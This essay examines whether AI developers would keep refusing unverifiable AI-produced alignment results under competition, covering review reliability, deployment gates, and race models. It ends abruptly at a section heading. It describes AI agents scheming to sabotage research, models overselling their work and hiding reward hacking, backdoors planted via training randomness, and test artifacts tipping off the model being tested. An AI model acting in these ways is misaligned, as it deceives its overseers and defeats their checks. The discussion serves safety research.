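# Whether AI developers would keep refusing unverifiable AI-produced alignment results under competition and fast takeoff

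## Delegating alignment research to AI and checking the results

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, even when the systems are unsupervised or more capable than those people. Researchers train models to behave better, test them for deception and other faults, examine their internal workings, and try to work out what would count as good evidence that a future system is safe. Nobody yet has a method that reliably carries over to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert. Some leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to find one by having AI systems do much of the research. These developers would then have to decide which results to rely on while rivals may be pressing ahead.

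### Why developers want AI to do the research

People who can do this work are scarce, with perhaps 600 working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report having far more promising directions than researchers to follow them, so working on well-specified problems takes researchers' time away from the vaguer ones that most need human judgement. AI labour is also cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) estimate that each of their AI researchers cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while they paid their human experts $150 an hour.

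Speed is a stronger reason than cost to delegate alignment research to AI. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes two feedback loops, in which capable AI speeds up the development of more capable AI and can also speed up safety research. If AI does the capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, those people will probably run out of time, unless the problem turns out to be small or developers hold back. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it announced the work by Chen and colleagues in August 2026, saying that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

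Jan Leike, who headed alignment teams first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, gave the best-known version of the plan. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argued that humans need only a "minimal viable product", an automated alignment researcher good enough to speed up further progress, rather than a once-and-for-all solution. Interviewed by Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he said OpenAI planned to train a roughly human-level alignment researcher, give it as many of the team's tasks as possible, and ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. Carlsmith argues that building such a researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence unaided could build the researcher first and have fast, plentiful help with the rest.

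Anthropic has already delegated part of its alignment research to AI. According to *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), its model Claude writes almost all of the alignment team's research code, runs standard experiments mostly by itself and does most of the reading of model transcripts. In an informal poll, the team's managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep these tools.

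### Each model helps to assess the next

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describe how the plan would run over successive model generations. Agent N, working in many copies alongside human researchers, studies how to align its successor, Agent N+1. The work ends in an overall safety assessment:

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

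This is the probability, given all the evidence, that the new model is not strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The approach depends on Agent 0 not scheming and on the gap between successive agents staying small enough for each to handle the research its successor requires.

When assessing Agent N+1, the developer must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent N+2. A mistake about one model can therefore undermine the assessments of later models.

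The human share of the work shrinks as N grows. Early on, people choose the targets and weigh the evidence, while agents run experiments, build test environments and watch for misbehaviour. Later, the agents invent research methods and metrics and draft the assessments, and people review the work much as a funding body reads its grantees' reports. Hand-off comes after that, when humans no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. Carlsmith notes that a human-level automated researcher does not imply hand-off. People could let the work run and step in only where they find a problem.

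Bowkis and colleagues see three ways for the loop to fail. A scheming agent might sabotage the research. Agents and people together might find no way to align the next model, in which case the developer at least knows it. Or the assessment might look compelling but be wrong. Their paper is about the third failure, which can happen without a hostile AI if people judge the research badly.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and three classes of research

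Some research is much easier to judge than the rest. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but people can still judge some of them well. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks hard to supervise when people's judgement of the work is systematically wrong, so their approval is no sign that the answer is right.

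Alignment research produces more results that are hard to check than capabilities research does. To improve capabilities, researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust it and repeat. Alignment researchers cannot give a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. Instead, they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the model they care about. Combining the evidence also takes judgement. Ten papers may each suggest that the next model is safe, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings.

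Scientists have often misjudged whether a theory was right. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to drop it. Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the error, but alignment researchers might discover such an error only after a misaligned model was already in use.

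Even jobs that seem clearly defined require judgement. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

Carlsmith sorts research in a slightly different way, by the means people have of evaluating it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a metric improved. Wen and colleagues supply an alignment example. They set AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, an analogue of humans supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The metric is the performance gap recovered:

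PGR = (student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with true answers − weak model)

Each term is a score on held-out test questions. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

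Carlsmith's second class is normal science, such as the work done in biology and physics departments. People evaluate this work by asking whether an experiment was well run, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. One of his alignment examples is the finding that language models become notably misaligned after training on insecure code. He also includes mathematics, because humans have long been fairly good at checking proofs, with or without a computer.

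That leaves conceptual research, where neither experiment nor proof can give an answer by the time someone needs it, so people must judge by thinking and arguing. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, he cites the early analysis of how a trained model might acquire an objective different from the one its developers intended. Relativity does not count, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test it. A question can also move from one category to another, as when researchers became able to run experiments on some hypotheses about deceptive models that had been purely theoretical.

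The classes of work depend on one another. Work that improves a metric requires someone to choose the metric, so Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups the design of benchmarks and metrics with conceptual research. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing evaluations. Carlsmith considers combining diverse evidence into a risk assessment at least partly conceptual. If he is right, the loop's final product is partly the kind of work that people are worst at judging. He is still cautiously optimistic, because automated experiments could improve people's judgment. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.

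In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by an AI. Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs, counting only judgements they were highly confident in. It rose to 77% on the 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the human preference on 60% of those pairs. These figures bear on research taste more than on the checking of finished work, since experiments could still show whether a proposal was good. But Bowkis and colleagues include deciding which research directions deserve effort in their list of hard-to-supervise tasks.

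### Is checking easier than producing?

The plan assumes that people can recognise good alignment research more easily than they can do it. Leike defends this as a general principle, "evaluation is easier than generation", in a 2022 essay. Computer science has a formal version, in that most computer scientists believe some problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly (the class NP) are not ones it can solve quickly (the class P). There are looser everyday examples too, such as spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play, or buyers who can compare phones without being able to build one.

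Leike's most relevant evidence comes from peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes upwards of 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees reached the same decision on 77% of papers. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two committees choosing at random would agree a little over 60% of the time at a conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions, but the reviewers clearly did better than that. Leike also points out that if nobody can recognise good alignment research, purely human research faces the same problem, because whoever found a solution could not persuade anyone else to use it.

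Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on how humans might supervise more capable AI, has made a similar argument. He says that in mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising a good idea is far easier than having one, even without a formal statement to check it against. He thinks reviewers may be easy to fool in a short review, but in a long one, where informed critics look for flaws, doing good work soon becomes an easier way to pass than fooling them.

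John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, thinks this is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that almost any object in his house, such as a keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, has flaws that make its owner's life worse and that would have been worth paying to remove. Buyers don't notice these flaws without close study, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. A developer that delegates alignment research without knowing what to look for would likewise miss flaws in the results.

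When a reader brought up P and NP, Wentworth answered that most real problems are not in NP, because nobody can write down a test for a correct solution. For example, he could not specify what would make a refrigerator the best one for his own long-term values. Even a purported proof that one was best would not help, since he could not tell whether it assumed the right values. In another of his examples, which is closer to alignment, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that gets a single launch, and the launch fails. The worker who built the backup connector cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether that part was to blame.

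Wentworth's household examples are weaker evidence than he takes them to be. A shopper doesn't need the best possible refrigerator, only a better one than he could make himself, and one commenter found that popular products tend to have hidden virtues. But safety research leaves less room for error, and Leike concedes some exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than producing it. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer unaware of the trick would approve the code.

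Carlsmith's essay also weakens the comparison with human research. People judge work partly by what they know of the process behind it, and a human colleague is usually trying to get the answer right. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that models often oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on harder tasks.

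The two sides are partly measuring different things. Leike and Christiano compare the effort of checking with the effort of producing, but a safety decision depends on what share of the results that pass review are correct. A reviewer can work quickly, with little effort, and do much better than chance while still occasionally missing a serious error. Mistakenly rejecting good work does little harm when AI can produce more of it. Leike doubts that unaided humans could reject every bad alignment proposal, and he puts his hopes in reviewers with AI assistance.

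Some kinds of work are much easier to check than others, so one natural response is to delegate only what people can check. An early version of the idea appears in Leike's 2022 essay, where he wrote that researchers must mistrust the model's work and "discard it if we can't rigorously evaluate it". Chen and colleagues followed this principle by having their agents reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy, for which benchmarks already exist, so that they could use a benchmark instead of fallible human judgment to tell whether a fix worked. Under a verifiable-only policy, a developer would apply the principle to everything it relies on, accepting an AI-produced alignment result only if people could check it without trusting the AI that produced it. If the policy worked, a developer that lacked an answer would know this instead of wrongly believing that it had one.

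By January 2026, Leike was describing the goal as a model that is as good at alignment research as its makers and "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well. He expected people to be able to follow such a model's work, but they could trust the model without checking each result. A developer that refused results it couldn't verify would have to discard answers that looked right, to questions it needed to settle before its next release, while a rival might be acting on answers with no better support. It is far from clear that any developer would keep doing this.

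## What a verifiable-only policy permits and forbids

A verifiable-only policy lets a developer rely on an AI-produced alignment result only if it has been verified by a computer-checked proof, an experiment, or a kind of review that reliably catches errors in that sort of work. The developer may not rely on a result that has passed none of these checks, even if it looks right to reviewers.

The condition about trust is stricter than it sounds, because people usually judge work partly by who did it. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it, and observes that most real checking mixes the two. In one of his examples, an employer's code review can catch honest mistakes but not bugs the programmer is hiding. The employer can still use the review if it has good evidence that the programmer is honest. A developer with a verifiable-only policy can't use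 the same review on an AI's code, because it works only if the AI isn't hiding anything. The developer would first have to show that the review catches hidden bugs too, perhaps by planting some and counting how many the reviewers find.

### What counts as relying on a result

A verifiable-only policy must forbid a developer's researchers to rely on AI work that nobody can check when they make a safety decision. The developer could also forbid them to ask an AI for such work, read it, or take ideas from it, but these bans are not essential.

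An untrustworthy source of ideas does little harm when the check that follows is sound. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes this arrangement in mathematics, where a language model searches for a proof and a small trusted program checks it. If the model makes a mistake, the check may fail, but a false statement cannot pass. Much the same holds for theories. A researcher might read an AI's speculative essay on how deception arises in training, derive a prediction from it and run the experiment. If the prediction holds, the developer relies on the experiment, and the essay can remain speculative. If the developer had banned requests for such essays, it would only have lost the idea.

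A wider ban has some merit, because a manager who has read forty pages of skilled argument that the next model is safe may weigh the other evidence differently without noticing. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval leaves an AI's remaining errors concentrated among those that reviewers tend to miss. But a developer could deal with this more easily by keeping unverified arguments away from the people who make the final decision.

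An AI's ideas also influence which research gets done. If an AI proposes all the experiments, people can check each one and still depend on the AI to have chosen the right ones. Twenty sound tests of honesty are poor evidence that a model is honest if the AI left out the one the model would have failed. A developer who relies on these tests is relying on the unverified claim that they cover what matters, which the policy already forbids.

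A simple test of whether a developer relied on a result is whether the developer would have decided differently without it. This test covers results that nobody cites formally but everyone has in mind. It also covers warnings. If an AI argues that the next model is dangerous and nobody can check the argument, the policy, read literally, forbids the developer to delay because of it. That seems wrong, since a false warning causes a delay, while a false reassurance can put a misaligned model into use. Carlsmith thinks automated research could be very useful for producing evidence of danger even if it never produced a solution. The sensible version of the policy therefore restricts only results that favour going ahead.

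### Why the policy needs a deployment gate

The policy limits which answers a developer may accept but leaves open what the developer should do while it has none. For example, a company might ask its AI researchers whether its new model would deceive people when it believed nobody was watching, and get a convincing answer that no one can check. If the company rejects the answer but releases the model anyway, it has followed the policy and still doesn't know whether the model would deceive people.

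A verifiable-only policy lacks a deployment gate, a rule that a model may not be trained, used internally or released until stated safety questions have answers. A gate alone is not enough either, because any persuasive answer would satisfy it, whether or not people can check it. A developer with both has to find an answer that people can check, restrict the model's use until the question no longer matters, or wait.

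The policy also needs a gate that stays shut until someone has given an adequate answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will hold back, or have to hold back, a model that shows signs of trouble. A gate built on that principle alone would stay open until someone found a problem. Combined with a literal verifiable-only policy, it could make a developer less careful than it would be with no policy at all, because the developer would set aside every warning it couldn't verify, find no verified evidence against the model, and proceed.

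Two leading developers moved towards such gates in late 2026, and both placed them before or during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, would require structured safety documentation for any frontier reinforcement-learning run to continue. OpenAI's eventual goal is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about the risk. Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models, and delayed pretraining from November to January to meet it, according to a passage from Amodei's essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Gates this early are useful because a model can do research on its successor, or cause harm inside the company, before any customer sees it. A verifiable-only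 policy would supply the rule that each gate still needs for deciding which answers are good enough to pass.

A gate also makes it easier to use unverified work sensibly. Suppose an AI invents a training method that seems to reduce deception, but nobody can tell whether it works on very capable models. A company that will deploy regardless is probably safer using the method, so refusing it could do harm. A company with a gate can use the method as an extra precaution and still treat its effectiveness on those models as an open question.

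Adding a precaution works only if it leaves the other evidence intact. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model against bad intentions visible in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's reward hacking (cheating on the measure of success) without removing it. A developer that added such training, thinking it harmless, would damage one of its own means of checking the model.

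### Four hard cases

A computer-checked proof can be valid and still prove the wrong statement, even though such proofs look like the clearest case of a verifiable result. Eigner and colleagues point out that any such check involves three things: the claim a person cares about, the formal version the computer examines, and the verdict. A good proof checker makes the verdict reliable for the formal version, but it cannot establish whether the formal version means the same as the claim.

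Mathematicians who use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, know that a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives a line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no proof of it could pass. An expert would notice this mistake at once, but other statements are much harder to read. One current attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's standard library. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not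 state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed so.

A Lean proof can differ subtly from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version. One estimate in the written proof requires four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean estimate is weaker because it requires five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but object that it does not show the written argument to be correct, because the AI proved some steps differently. They also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully.

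Formal proof is still useful to a developer. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of the standard library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. People had to understand the statement but did not have to read the proof.

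An alignment proof should meet the same standard, and the hard part will usually be stating what is to be proved. Alignment researchers have not agreed on a definition of deception in the way that number theorists agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, and Carlsmith counts attempts to formalise notions such as agency as conceptual research. A developer may therefore rely on the formal theorem, but may rely on the claim in ordinary words only if reviewers can reliably tell that the two match. Eigner and colleagues suggest that people fix the claim before any tool runs, so that the AI cannot quietly replace it with an easier one. They also suggest altering one assumption at a time and running the check again. If the proof still passes after someone removes an assumption that ought to matter, it never used that assumption.

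*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an AI researcher, built with Claude Sonnet 5, that trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to behave better. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model came close to the released version's alignment scores. The experiment covered ten known failures, and the paper states that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment.

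The policy should draw its line at that caveat. The developer may rely on the claim that the scores improved, because anyone with the models can rerun the tests. It may not rely on the claim that the model is now aligned, because that depends on whether the ten failures represent the ones that matter. Wen and colleagues saw this kind of gap when their agents' benchmark success did not clearly carry over to a production model. The gap could widen once AI agents also design the benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues expect flaws in such a metric to be hard to spot and to spread into all the research that optimises against it.

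**An argument that other AIs have approved.** Approval by a panel of different AI systems isn't enough to meet the definition. None of them produced the argument, but the review must also be reliable for that kind of work. Agreement among AIs doesn't establish that, because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree about it. Eigner and colleagues, citing Bastounis and colleagues, report that a 2026 project translated 26 textbooks into Lean and left most of the checking of meaning to other AIs, and that many of the resulting statements were wrong. Using systems from different companies may help a little, but even programs written by separate teams are known to fail on the same inputs.

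The policy could still let AI reviewers approve work if their accuracy had been tested. A developer could give them finished work with known errors, including deliberately hidden ones, and measure how many they catch. If they did well, their approval would count for work of the same kind. Such a test is very hard to assemble for conceptual arguments, because people often disagree about which arguments are wrong. Until someone assembles one, a panel's approval of a conceptual argument is itself unverified. The panel's objections are more useful, because a person can often confirm a specific mistake directly once an AI points it out. The developer can therefore use AI critics to reject work long before it can use them to approve it.

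The policy permits experiments that an AI invented, even ones no human would have thought of, if people can rerun them. Much of the benefit of automated research would probably come from such experiments.

Rerunning the same code may not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names its test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Every rerun would repeat the flaw and give the same reassuring result. For mathematical checks, Eigner and colleagues have each tool start from the original claim, never from another tool's code, so that one misreading doesn't spread to all of them. Alignment researchers could likewise rebuild important experiments from a plain description of the question. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) goes further, recommending that researchers treat safety results as provisional until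 several teams have tried hard to break them and failed. Applying that standard to every result would be demanding, but it is reasonable for the few results on which a release depends.

In all four cases, the developer has to check a particular claim, and it can easily check a narrower claim than the one it relies on. A developer that labels whole papers "verified" will often make this mistake. It would do better to write down the exact claim each decision depends on and ask which checks that claim has passed.

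### The overall safety assessment

A gate usually depends on the very broad claim that the next model is not scheming. No single proof or experiment is likely to establish this, so someone has to combine many results into an overall safety assessment. Even if every result has passed its own check, combining them is a separate step that can introduce enormous errors.

Bowkis and colleagues' example of ten papers that share an assumption shows how, once it has numbers in it. The figures here are only illustrative. Before reading anything, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. A paper will come out favourable with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is scheming. All ten papers are favourable. If they are independent,

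P(ten favourable | safe) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

P(ten favourable | scheming) = 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

Each paper triples the odds that the model is safe rather than scheming, so ten papers multiply those odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000, which is low enough that most people would deploy it.

Now suppose that all ten papers depend on one theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is false. If it is false, every paper comes out favourable with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is scheming, so the papers carry no information. Then

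P(ten favourable | scheming) = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

P(scheming | ten favourable) ≈ 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.35) ≈ 0.09

The remaining risk is about 9%, more than 5,000 times the first estimate. It can be this high even if nothing is wrong with any of the papers and independent teams have replicated every experiment.

More papers of the same kind hardly help. Three would bring the risk down to 12%, ten would bring it to 9%, and a thousand would leave it there, because by then almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the theory is false. One more favourable paper that did not depend on the theory would cut the risk to about 3%. A developer with plenty of AI labour should therefore use it to test the shared assumption, or to produce evidence that doesn't depend on that assumption, before producing more papers that do.

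The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which none of the ten papers supplies. The final risk is about 2% if that figure is 2%, and about 17% if it is 20%. Two careful people could read the same verified papers, choose different figures and reach opposite decisions about deployment, with no experiment to show in time which figure was right.

In practice, papers can share errors for more reasons than a common theory. Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of correlated error: the AI agents share weights and training data, the human reviewers share biases, and the research shares methods and concepts. Groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem related. These correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

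An AI could reduce the amount of research people have to check by picking out the few papers that matter most, but Bowkis and colleagues object that the developer would then be trusting the AI's choice. They suggest instead that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people would have time to check. A second agent would score the condensed version by trying to predict the original conclusions from it. This would help reviewers keep up, but a mistake running through the whole body of research would probably survive, because the condensed version scores well if it leads to the original conclusions, right or wrong. Diagrams of how the pieces of evidence depend on one another, which some safety engineers already use, would show where a figure like the 10% is needed, but somebody would still have to choose the figure.

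Under a verifiable-only policy, a person has to propose the figure. If an AI proposed 2% and the developer deployed because of it, the developer would be relying on an unverified result at the most important point in the process. AI can still list possible shared assumptions, do the arithmetic and look for mistakes in people's reasoning.

People are not known to be good at this either. *Training AI to do alignment research* proposes that a developer ask a "parliament" of AI advisers whether to deploy a model, and defer to them if the process reaches better conclusions than people would. The developer could first test the advisers by withholding training data from after 2020 and checking whether they can forecast events or discover important results from those years. If the advisers were better calibrated than people, a verifiable-only policy would produce worse assessments than deferring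 to them.

The developer can check AI advisers' judgment against events since 2020, whose outcomes are known, but would have to assume that this skill carries over to judging whether a more capable model is scheming, where the answer is not known. The advisers may also share training, and therefore blind spots, with the agents that produced the evidence. Human judges have blind spots too, but probably not all the same ones. For now that seems a good enough reason to leave the assessment with people, provided they are allowed to conclude that they can't tell. If they can't defend any figure for the chance that a shared assumption is false, the question at the gate remains unanswered and the model has to wait.

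## Why competition tempts developers to accept unverified results

Waiting at a deployment gate for a verifiable answer would cost a company without rivals some revenue, but a company with rivals could lose its lead to one that was less careful. There is a fairly simple argument that developers with rivals would give up a verifiable-only policy:

1. Some questions at the gate have no verifiable answer by the time the developer needs one.
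2. Accepting an unverified answer saves time.
3. The unverified answer looks right, so the risk of accepting it seems small.
4. The developer expects its rivals to accept unverified answers of their own.
5. Outsiders would find it hard to tell that the developer had broken its policy.

If all five are true, a developer can gain time at little apparent risk by breaking the policy, and will probably fall behind by following it.

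### How well the premises hold up

One question without a verifiable answer is enough to hold up a release. Suppose a developer must answer ten questions before release, and each has a 90% chance of getting a verifiable answer in time. If those chances are independent, the chance of answering all ten in time is only about 35%. A developer can often avoid the need for an answer by restricting how the model is used, say to answering customers' questions under close monitoring. But when developers are competing, the most valuable use of a new model is probably research on its successor, and the hard questions matter most for that use.

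How much time a developer saves by accepting unverified results, and what that time is worth, is less obvious. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs in a takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. In the model, a lab that cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50% to 25% finishes in about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is this short because the lab keeps adding chips, so the work it postpones runs on more of them.

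In Gan's model, labs hurry almost entirely because four months could still decide who wins the market. When all three labs are racing, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the risk of catastrophe added up over the period) by 0.083. A lab with no prize to win, which discounted later profits and ignored the share of the risk that falls on its rivals, would accept a month's delay for any reduction above 0.0075. Competition for the prize must account for the rest of the racing labs' reluctance to delay, because Gan assumes that they put half their computing power into research and then solves for how fierce the contest must be to make them want to. The calculation shows how much of the hurry must come from rivalry if labs really behave this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

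An answer that looks right is some evidence that it is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often reviewers approve wrong answers. Suppose half of an AI's safety arguments are wrong, and reviewers approve 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 40% of the approved arguments are wrong, which is only slightly better than the 50% before review. The company can also keep asking for new arguments until reviewers approve one. If the model is unsafe, every argument for its safety is wrong, but reviewers who judge five of them independently have about a 99% chance of approving at least one. A developer that adopted a policy of refusing unverified results presumably knew all this and could give approval very little weight. But nobody knows how often reviewers approve wrong arguments of the kind at hand, so managers who want to go ahead can assume the rate is low.

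Developers may race because they expect their rivals to, even if none of them wants to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms. Each would stop if it were sure the other would, but suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. Both firms race until disaster strikes if trust is low, while two firms that are willing to stop almost certainly do so if trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

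Some experimental evidence suggests that people copy a rival's risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. A "safe" move took a player forward one step, while an "unsafe" move took them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor the players' attitudes to risk made a detectable difference. Players were more likely to play unsafe just after their opponent had, and more likely to switch to safe after their opponent had played safe.

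The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made unsafe play significantly rarer in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113), and the researchers ran these analyses only after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. The players also weren't running companies. The result on copying is more consistent, and it applies to safe play as well as unsafe play, so a developer that visibly keeps its policy may make its rivals a little more careful.

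Rivals can respond to a firm that breaks an agreement to slow down only if they can see that it has. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can hide their internal models for a fixed time before deploying them. A firm could agree to advance no faster than safety research, then secretly go at full speed, and its rival would find out only after the delay. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and the delay is six months, the cheating firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough.

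Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outsiders who follow a company's internal research, as a way to shorten the delay. This would help, but evaluators can more easily observe how capable a hidden model is than why the company decided to go ahead with it. An evaluator who reads the final safety report may not know which arguments persuaded the people who made the decision, though the company's own staff are much more likely to know.

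### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote down an early mathematical version of the race, and much of the later work builds on it. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. The model has four variables besides the precautions that each team chooses:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
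- μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team picks a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. For a developer with a verifiable-only policy, s is roughly how much checking it insists on before going ahead.

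Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. At equilibrium the two are equal:

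se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, teams take full precautions and the race is perfectly safe.

When each team knows only its own capability, it sets its precautions at s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader wins and sets s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A leader with a small lead takes few precautions because taking more would let the runner-up overtake it.

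The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity, μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| n = 5, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| n = 2, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| n = 2, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity and a higher μ, meaning that capability matters more, always reduce the risk. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first among five.

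Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows anything about capabilities, because a team that learns it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to cut corners.

The percentages shouldn't be taken literally, because they are high partly due to the model's assumption that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The model is more useful for showing that teams can all dislike disaster and choose sensibly, yet still take fewer precautions than any of them would want the winner to take. Under some conditions in the model, competition does no harm, so it doesn't support the claim that a race must reduce safety.

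### What later models change

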